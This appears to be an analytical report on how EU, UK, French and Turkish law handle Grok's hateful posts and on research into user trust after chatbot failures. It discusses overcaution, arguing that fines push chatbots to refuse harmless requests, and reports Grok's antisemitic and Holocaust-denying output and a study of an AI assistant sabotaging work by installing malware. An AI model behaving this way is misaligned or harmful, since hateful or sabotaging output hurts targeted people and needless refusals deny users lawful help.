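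The Commission's notice names illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to physical and mental well-being. Its examples are all sexual images, but they are only examples, and illegal content also includes Holocaust denial in countries that ban it. According to the full press release, which IT-Online reprinted, the Commission had already asked X about Grok's antisemitic posts in a request for information on 19 September 2025. The Commission can therefore act on hateful text, but it could find X in breach over the images alone and never rule on the antisemitic posts.

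The Commission is investigating whether X produced the special report before launching Grok's features. If it didn't, a report written now couldn't undo that breach. Some summaries are misleading about this. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) describes the report as something the Commission has requested, and Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, writes that X will have to produce it.

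The case was still open in early December 2026. The Commission can inspect X's offices, interview people and impose interim measures while it investigates, but it has no deadline. Its earlier case against X took two years from the opening of proceedings to a fine. At that pace, a decision on Grok would come in early 2028, by which time xAI will probably have replaced the model several times.

X received that earlier fine, of €120 million in December 2025, for misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate record of its advertising and poor access to data for researchers, not for hate. The poor access does affect what anyone can know about the chatbot, since outside researchers need data from X to count Grok's hateful replies. In July 2026, the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

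### A chatbot missing from three risk reports

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three annual risk reports X has published under the Act mentioned Grok as a potential risk. She studied the corporate and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and in both cases X should have assessed its risks.

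Her finding is serious, but there are two reasons for caution. The Commission says X has deployed Grok on the platform since 2024, so the first report may have been too early to include it. The DSA also lets companies remove confidential material from the published versions, so X could have told the Commission something about Grok that outsiders haven't seen. It is hard, though, to think of a good reason to keep the chatbot's existence out of a public report.

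Grok should count as a related system that X must assess under the DSA, because it replies to people's posts from an account on X and users can summon it by name. X's strongest counterargument would probably be that the DSA doesn't list which related systems an assessment must cover, and that a different company, xAI, developed Grok. Excluding Grok on those grounds would leave the term "related system" with almost no meaning and let a platform avoid assessing its riskiest feature by assigning it to a sister company.

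Vergnolle also doubts that X did a good job of assessing the risks it did include. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small might explain why Grok kept posting for hours after xAI noticed the problem in July, though the documents are about safety work in general, not that day.

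### What ChatGPT's designation covers

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Its search feature had 159.1 million users in the EU, up from 120.4 million in October 2025, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) for the later figure and Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) for the earlier one. *Searching for Answers* argued that a service that writes answers from web pages does the job of a search engine even if it doesn't return a list of links.

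OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. It must also publish a record of its adverts and report on its content moderation twice a year. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, points out that companies choose their own auditors. Some of the duties fit a chatbot awkwardly. For example, a very large service must offer at least one recommendation system that doesn't use profiling, which is harder to picture for a conversation than for a feed of posts.

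It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites an example from Politico in which the DSA should apply when a user asks for the names of the candidates in a local election, but may not when the user then discusses whom to vote for. By the same reasoning, OpenAI would have to consider the risk that ChatGPT searches the web and repeats a neo-Nazi site's claims, but perhaps not the risk that it makes similar claims without searching.

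To get around this, Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the conversational part of ChatGPT could count as a related system of the search engine, just as Vergnolle thinks Grok may be a related system of X. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and gives the Commission power to investigate related systems "where applicable", which leaves open whether the conversational part is one. The Commission's decision on Grok could influence its answer for ChatGPT.

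The broader reading makes more sense. Users type into one box, and many couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had searched the web for a particular answer. The same model, with the same safety training, writes the reply in both cases, so it would take OpenAI extra effort to assess only one kind of reply.

The Commission could have tried to classify ChatGPT as a platform instead. That category covers services that spread other people's content to the public, and it comes with protection from liability for it. Stan argues that the label would have implied that a model's output is third-party material. That would have helped OpenAI make the argument that the Munich court rejected when Google used it to defend AI Overviews.

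### Illegal hatred in the UK

Since 17 March 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required companies to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content on their services. The Act, as passed in 2023, covers search services and services where users can see what other users share. A chatbot that answers one person in private without searching the web could fall outside it. Ministers promised in February 2026 to close this gap.

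The Act can treat a bot as a user, but not if the platform controls it, which seems to exclude Grok. However, the Act also covers text that a user creates with an automated tool. When someone tags Grok and asks for a vulgar joke, its public reply fits that description quite well. In its lawsuit against an American user, xAI described Grok as a tool under the user's control, which would help to bring Grok's replies under the Act.

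The more important limit is that the content must be illegal. In England and Wales, stirring up religious hatred is a crime only if the words are threatening and the person using them intends to stir up hatred. The law protects insults and ridicule aimed at religions, so much of the abuse of Islam and Hinduism that Grok posted in March 2026 may have been legal. Intent is also hard to apply to a chatbot. Under the Online Safety Act, companies must consider the state of mind of whoever controls the bot, which could mean the user who asked for the post or the company that runs Grok.

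Grok's posts about football disasters are harder to classify because a post can be illegal without being hate speech. As Elliott mentions, prosecutors have been pursuing fans for chants that mock the Hillsborough disaster.

Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In extreme cases, it can ask a court to block the service. According to Elliott, nobody had announced any change to the rules in response to the "vulgar" posts at the time.

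Ofcom is dealing with X on two fronts:

| | Hate and terrorism | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Started | Ofcom accepted commitments from X on 15 May 2026 | Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January 2026 |
| Main concern | Illegal posts that stay up after people report them | Sexualised images, including images of children |
| Position in October 2026 | X had met its targets for reviewing reports faster, but Ofcom was still concerned | Ofcom had moved on to deciding whether X broke the law |

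Ofcom treats X's commitments on illegal content as separate from its Grok investigation, according to *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says* (Figueiredo, 2026). The commitments followed several attacks on British Jews and evidence from groups that monitor antisemitism and anti-Muslim hatred (Ofcom, 2026). Both could easily miss hateful text from Grok, because the commitments are mainly about how quickly X handles complaints, which is too late to stop a chatbot from posting, and the investigation began with images.

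In its October update, Ofcom found that X had fixed most of its problems with age checks, and said it would concentrate on illegal content and the handling of complaints, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Both subjects could include a racist reply from the chatbot but, as in the EU, the regulator could reach a decision without considering one.

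### Prosecutors and blocked posts

Criminal law can deal with particular words much more directly. In November 2025, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. France has banned denial of the Nazis' crimes against humanity since 1990, with penalties of up to a year in prison and a €45,000 fine. Paris prosecutors added Grok's comments to an existing investigation of X. In May 2026, they sought charges against Musk and X that included denial of crimes against humanity, Newsday reported.

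The French law forbids a fairly specific claim, so it avoids the vagueness of "systemic risk". But a criminal court normally has to find a person or company responsible, and nobody at xAI seems to have chosen the words about Auschwitz. Prosecutors may be able to show that someone knew what Grok was writing and let it continue. That resembles the argument in Starbuck's defamation case against Google, except that the French case could lead to a conviction rather than damages.

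Turkey acted faster. On 9 July 2025, the day after Grok praised Hitler, a court in Ankara ordered a block on some of Grok's replies, which had insulted President Erdoğan and others, and prosecutors opened an investigation. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, where prosecutors have often used the law against journalists and opposition politicians.

Blocking specific posts limits the harm from them but doesn't stop the chatbot from writing more. Blocking the whole service would stop the chatbot, along with everything useful that people do there. The DSA sets a very high threshold for blocking a service. According to Peers, this can essentially happen only if the platform refuses to remove illegal content and a court is involved.

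### Can regulators reduce lawful hatred without censoring people?

The Turkish order shows why many people distrust any government that wants to control what a chatbot says. European regulators have better safeguards, but "negative effects on fundamental rights" is a vague standard for judging hateful but legal text. Two sensible assessors could read the same 1,000 replies and disagree about how many were a problem. Vergnolle concedes that contested content will be harder to regulate than images of child abuse, which almost everyone agrees are illegal.

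Defenders of the DSA reply that it regulates systems rather than opinions. In an article described by PPC Land, former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager and two co-authors argued that risk assessments address the structural design of platforms, not individual pieces of content. This is convincing for some safeguards, because a regulator can require X to test updates, keep logs and switch off a malfunctioning bot without deciding which opinions are hateful. It is less convincing when the regulator has to decide whether a filter is strict enough, because someone must then decide what the filter should catch.

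The threat of fines could also lead companies to block lawful speech without any regulator asking them to. A company can be fined 6% of its turnover for letting through too much illegal hate speech, while a chatbot that refuses too often only annoys its users. The cheapest response is to make the filter stricter, which also blocks more lawful speech.

Some evidence from social media supports the concern. According to PPC Land, users in the EU challenged 16 million removal decisions by TikTok and Meta in the second half of 2024 and won 35% of the challenges, or about 5.6 million. The share of all the companies' removals that were unjustified is probably below PPC Land's estimate of more than a third, because people are more likely to challenge a removal that looks wrong. The number of successful challenges is still large, and it shows that appeals can correct many of the mistakes. People who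 can't get an answer from a chatbot don't have that remedy, because they have no deleted post to appeal.

The DSA partly addresses over-blocking. Article 34 requires companies to consider people's rights, including freedom of expression, and Article 35 requires them to pay particular attention to how their safeguards affect those rights. A regulator could therefore ask X and OpenAI to report how often their chatbots refuse harmless questions about racism or the Holocaust, and how often they produce hateful replies. That would make over-blocking a compliance problem too. Without such figures, a company has a strong incentive to refuse when in doubt.

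The US government objects to the whole approach. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the €120 million fine "an attack on all American tech platforms and the American people by foreign governments", and the Trump administration later barred five European officials from entering the country. X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier answered that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws to protect its citizens and was enforcing them objectively.

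The EU's record doesn't support the claim that it is singling out American companies. By Peers's count, nearly half of the companies with very large services under the DSA are not American, and Temu's fine was larger than X's. X's fine also didn't punish anyone's opinions. Rubio would have a better argument if the Commission fined X for chatbot replies that Americans had requested and that are legal in the United States, but the Commission's powers concern risks within the EU, and X can apply different rules in different countries.

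American pressure could still affect the outcome. The Commission can end the Grok case by accepting commitments from X, which would be quicker than a decision and less likely to provoke Washington. X might agree to block certain images and promise better tests, which could help. But a settlement might not resolve whether a platform can leave its own chatbot out of its risk reports, and X could then claim that it can the next time Grok posts something hateful.

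## What do these failures do to users' trust?

Users decide quickly whether to believe a chatbot, sometimes after seeing one screenshot, whereas the European Commission may need two years to decide whether X took proper care with Grok. Researchers know little about how users make that decision. No published experiment seems to have measured how much people trust a chatbot after seeing it give openly hateful replies. The closest experiments involved factual mistakes, a sexist career suggestion and sabotage at work, so applying their results to hateful text takes some guesswork.

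### Trusting, using and relying

Someone can say they distrust a chatbot and still open it every day, perhaps checking everything it writes. Studies of "trust" therefore measure different things:

| What researchers measure | Typical evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | Ratings of how trustworthy a chatbot is | People may be rating its facts, its fairness or its maker |
| Continued use | Downloads, subscriptions, monthly users | People may stay because the chatbot is built into an app they already use |
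| Reliance | Whether people change an answer on the chatbot's advice | People may follow good and bad advice equally |

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) draws on psychological research that separates beliefs about a partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from the decision to depend on that partner. These beliefs can differ from one another. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), non-binary participants trusted a language model's performance more than women did, but did not trust its morality more.

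Calibrated trust matches how reliable a system is. A user with calibrated trust might accept a chatbot's recipe but check its legal advice. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes two ways trust can be miscalibrated. Some people approve AI answers without checking them because the answers sound fluent and confident, while others reject an accurate system after seeing it fail once. Companies that talk about restoring trust usually mean raising it, which is an improvement only if trust had fallen too low.

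### What a hateful reply is evidence of

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far a failure should change a user's mind:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the failure if the suspicion is true ÷ chance of the failure if it is false)

Suppose a user thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless with updates. If careless companies have a day-long public failure in 20% of years and careful ones in 2%, one such failure raises the probability that the company is careless from 50% to about 91%. Suppose the user also thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be good or bad at tax questions. If bad chatbots have these failures in 12% of years and good ones in 10%, the same failure raises the probability that this one is bad from 50% to only about 55%.

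The figures are invented, but how well a model knows tax law has little to do with whether anyone tested its latest instructions. If xAI's account of July 2025 is right, a few lines about tone caused Grok's hateful posts, and those lines wouldn't have made it much worse at arithmetic. But hateful output and factual errors aren't entirely separate problems. Grok also misidentified the woman in the screenshot, and a company that doesn't test its updates for hate may not test them for accuracy either.

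A single bad reply can be strong evidence of poor testing if an ordinary test should have caught it, as when a chatbot recommends Hitler in answer to a simple question. An obscure slur in one of ten million replies is much weaker evidence, since even a careful company's chatbot will eventually produce one.

Users' opinion of an AI's accuracy on one task carries over to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. Its accuracy differed from task to task, but if people rated its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task, they started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within each task they adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as fast as Bayes' rule prescribes. That fits poorly with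 the idea that people abandon a system after one failure. However, the experiment included no shocking mistakes, which may affect trust more than a run of small ones.

### After a chatbot gets something wrong

People can be slow to notice that a chatbot is unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an assistant that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen, and participants could change their own answers. In the first four conversations, some assistants were always right and others always wrong. The fifth conversation measured how much participants went along with the assistant after that experience.

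When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the accurate assistants 67% of the time and the inaccurate ones 21%. Without those answers, they followed the accurate assistants 38% of the time and the inaccurate ones 48%, so they relied on an assistant no less when its advice was always wrong. Reliance started high and fell only when people had evidence of mistakes.

Most readers would notice at once if a chatbot praised Hitler. A polite reply that treats a conspiracy theory as plausible is harder to recognize as a failure without checking the facts, and some readers may even like it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points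 on a seven-point scale among people whose chatbot promoted the theory, and by 0.37 among those whose chatbot debunked it. People also found the promoting chatbot more collaborative, possibly because it agreed with something they already half believed.

The difference in trust was small, and only marginal in a second experiment, and the researchers hadn't planned the comparison in advance. Still, a company can't assume that users will lose trust in a chatbot that makes extremist claims. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start.

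*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to studying offensive output. In one scenario, its 162 participants read about Alice, who tells a chatbot she likes solving problems and working in teams. The chatbot suggests nursing or teaching, and she asks whether it would have said the same to a boy. In other scenarios, the chatbot invents a source or gets a booking time wrong.

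Participants were no angrier about the sexist suggestion than about the other mistakes, and no more inclined to give up the chatbot. On average, they rated their anger and wish to stop using it at 3.27 out of 7, compared with 3.43 for the wrong time and 3.69 for the invented source. But they were less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the sexist suggestion than after the wrong time. Of the comments, 40% treated the suggestion as a minor error and 19% as a major one. A stereotype about careers is far milder than a racist insult, and the participants were only imagining themselves as Alice, so the average may be a poor guide to how people react when Grok insults them by name.

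One chatbot's misconduct can also lower people's opinion of others. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two experiments with about 700 Americans each. Some participants read about an assistant that had deliberately installed malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind, and others read about one that had installed ordinary software. Reading about the sabotage raised participants' rating of how likely chatbot assistants in general were to behave immorally from 2.74 to 3.93 out of 7. The rating for human assistants rose by a similar amount when the saboteur was human. In the second experiment, a single AI's sabotage damaged opinions of all AIs, but a single person's sabotage had no such effect on opinions of humans in general.

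All these experiments measured reactions within minutes or hours, so they can't show whether an effect lasts. Asking people about their past experience gives a rough idea. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of respondents said that invented answers hadn't changed their trust, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one. But some of those who reported a significant loss seem to have lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example.

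### Who takes the blame?

The survey firm YouGov asked 18,000 people in 17 markets who was responsible for making sure chatbots give accurate information. According to Research Live's *Brands deemed ‘most to blame’ for chatbot errors, study suggests*, 54% chose the company using the chatbot, 26% its developer and 3% the customers. People might answer differently about racism, since the question was about accuracy. Still, a shop that puts someone else's model on its website should expect most of the complaints.

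In an experiment reported in *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), people judged a technician who sometimes used AI. When the technician failed with AI support, trust in the technician fell, but trust in the AI did not change significantly.

People may blame a company less for its chatbot's failures when the chatbot seems human. Joo, in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked 180 people to divide responsibility for real incidents, including one in which a photo service had labelled Black people as gorillas. The more human the AI seemed, the more they blamed it and the less they blamed the company. In a later experiment, giving an AI a name and a hobby had the same effect, though the result was barely statistically significant.

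When participants could blame each party as much as they liked instead of dividing 100% of the blame among them, they did not blame the company any less. They always blamed the AI less than the humans involved. Joo collected the data in early 2022, before most people had talked to a chatbot like ChatGPT. The idea is still worth testing on Grok, which has a name and a cheeky manner, and which had instructions in July 2025 to reply "just like a human".

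### Apologies, explanations and corrections

Ashktorab and colleagues also asked participants to choose between apologies. Overall, they liked a bare "I'm sorry" least and an explanation of the error most. For the sexist suggestion, however, they preferred an apology that acknowledged how biased advice can limit someone's choices. The explanatory version blamed stereotypes in the training data, and some participants took this as an excuse. A company that answers a hateful failure with a technical explanation, as xAI did along with its apology, may get the same reaction. The study did not measure whether any of the apologies made people trust the chatbot more.

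*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) tested whether trust in a chatbot depends on who corrects its mistakes. A friendly chatbot called Drew made small talk with 120 people and told them something false about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction came later from Drew, a web page or an "expert" chatbot. All three corrected people's beliefs about equally well. People corrected by Drew rated its trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7, compared with 4.76 after the web page and 4.79 after the expert.

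Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction avoided damaging Drew's credibility. The experiment can't quite show that, because it had no group without a correction and didn't measure trust before the error. It does show that Drew was more credible after correcting the error than after someone else corrected it. An error about spinach is also a failure of competence, whereas users may see a racist reply as a failure of character.

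Research on robots suggests that this distinction matters. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reviews a study in which blaming an outside cause repaired trust best and admitting a lack of integrity repaired it worst. Companies seem to have noticed that shifting blame can help. *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures* (Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues, 2025) studies a "mirroring strategy", in which a company denies responsibility and points to causes such as customers' misuse. Musk's first response in July 2025 was similar, saying that Grok had been too compliant with users.

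Promises can also restore trust. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment in which a robot's promise to do better raised trust more than an explanation did. xAI promised new safeguards in May 2025, and by July anyone whose trust had recovered as a result was mistaken. If a promise restores trust whether or not the company has fixed anything, users' trust becomes a less accurate reflection of how reliable the product is.

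Sen and Lee mention earlier research in which apologies, explanations, denials and promises did not fully restore trust after a robot had failed repeatedly. Showing that the system had improved, however, raised trust above its original level in that research. A chatbot's developer could do the same by publishing its results on the same hostile threads before and after the fix.

### Grok's users after July 2025

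Grok kept growing after the July posts. MediaPost's *Latest Grok Model Drives Major Subscription Growth For xAI, Despite Concerns* and Appfigures' *Grok's Mobile Revenue More Than Doubled This Summer* both use data from Appfigures, an analytics firm. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026) gives later figures from a SpaceX filing.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
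|---|---|---|
| Daily downloads of Grok's iPhone app | 52,000 before Grok 4 | 197,000 in mid-July 2025 |
| Monthly mobile revenue, after app store fees | $2.6 million in June 2025 | $6.8 million in August 2025 |
| Monthly users of Grok features | About 89 million at the end of 2025 | About 117 million on 31 March 2026 |

The venture capital firm a16z, an investor in xAI, also reported that mobile use of Grok rose by nearly 40% in July 2025. But xAI released Grok 4 the day after the posts and introduced animated companions on 14 July. Both attracted customers, so the growth doesn't show whether the posts did any harm. Grok might have grown faster without the scandal, or the publicity might have helped it. The growth does rule out a loss of users large enough to cancel the effect of the new features.

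Total user counts also don't measure how many people left. If two million people gave up Grok in disgust and five million joined for the companions, the count would rise by three million. X has the records to run a better test, which would take people who saw the posts on 8 July and similar people who didn't, and compare how often each group used Grok over the following months.

The market researcher Sensor Tower estimated that Grok had less than 5% of the market for AI assistants in late May 2026, compared with 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026). Grok's reputation may be one reason for its small share, but it also entered the market later than ChatGPT and lacks Google's reach.

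The US government's decisions were mixed. On 14 July 2025, the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling as for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Such contracts take months to arrange, so officials had probably chosen xAI before the posts. Wired reported in August that the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for federal agencies, had dropped xAI from a planned offering after the posts. By late September, the GSA had agreed to offer Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents per agency.

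Businesses have their own reason to be careful, because their customers would hold them responsible for what the chatbot wrote, but the usage figures don't separate businesses from other users. A change in advertisers' spending on X that summer would also be hard to attribute to the chatbot, because many advertisers had already left over the moderation of users' posts.

### The people a chatbot insults

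Overall figures poorly reflect how a failure affects the people it targets. If a minority makes up 2% of a chatbot's users and a third of them leave, the total falls by less than 1%, which a good week of downloads would offset.

There is some direct evidence that exposure to discriminatory output hurts people. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), 20 South Koreans spent a session of two hours or more getting language models to produce discriminatory text about people like themselves. All were students or graduates of universities outside Seoul, a group that many South Koreans regard as inferior. They reported stress and more negative thoughts about their own group. They also felt empowered, because they were helping to protect others from the same treatment.

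The study had no control group, so some of the stress could have come from a long and tiring task. But Kim and colleagues had turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, and all participants knew what to expect. Someone who finds a racist reply under a holiday photo has had no warning and gets no sense of purpose from it. Kim and colleagues also cite research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did, so a company that relies on average ratings will underestimate the harm.

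The study didn't test whether targeted people stop using the service. Continued use would be weak evidence that they were unharmed, because people may keep using a chatbot they consider unfair if it is useful for their work. A person insulted by Grok might also have to leave X itself to get away from Grok's replies.

### Does publicity distort trust or correct it?

Companies have some reason to complain that news about failures lowers trust unfairly. In *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025), some interviewees had read so much about AI inventing answers that they considered it unusable. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews evidence that negative or exaggerated portrayals in popular media can heighten concern about AI. If people generalise as they did in the experiments by Manoli and colleagues, a careful company also loses trust when a careless one fails.

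Publicity falls mostly on chatbots that reply in public, and a company that publishes its failures can look worse than one that hides them. Fear of bad publicity may also push developers to make chatbots refuse too many harmless requests, a failure that rarely makes headlines.

The case for publicizing these failures starts with the finding by Jones and colleagues that people kept following bad advice unless someone told them the right answers. Few Grok users could judge its reliability for themselves. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that most people who use Grok on X do so only once, and that 17.8% of requests are for fact-checking. *@GrokSet* found that users also treat Grok as an arbiter in their arguments. Someone who asks it to settle a dispute about vaccines can't tell from one answer that it praised Hitler the week before, and this is even harder to discover if X has deleted the posts.

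The case for publicizing failures is stronger than the case for keeping them secret, because secrecy would protect careless companies along with careful ones. Publicity is unfair to careful companies mostly because headlines rarely include the details of a full incident record or any comparison with competitors. Publishing those details for every major chatbot would give users a reason to distinguish between companies and would remove the penalty for being the only one to admit a failure.

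Nobody seems to have tested whether users would make good use of such details. An experiment could show one group a headline about a failure, a second group a full incident record and a third group nothing, then measure how often each group followed the chatbot's good and bad advice. If the headline made people reject both kinds of advice, the companies' complaint would be justified.
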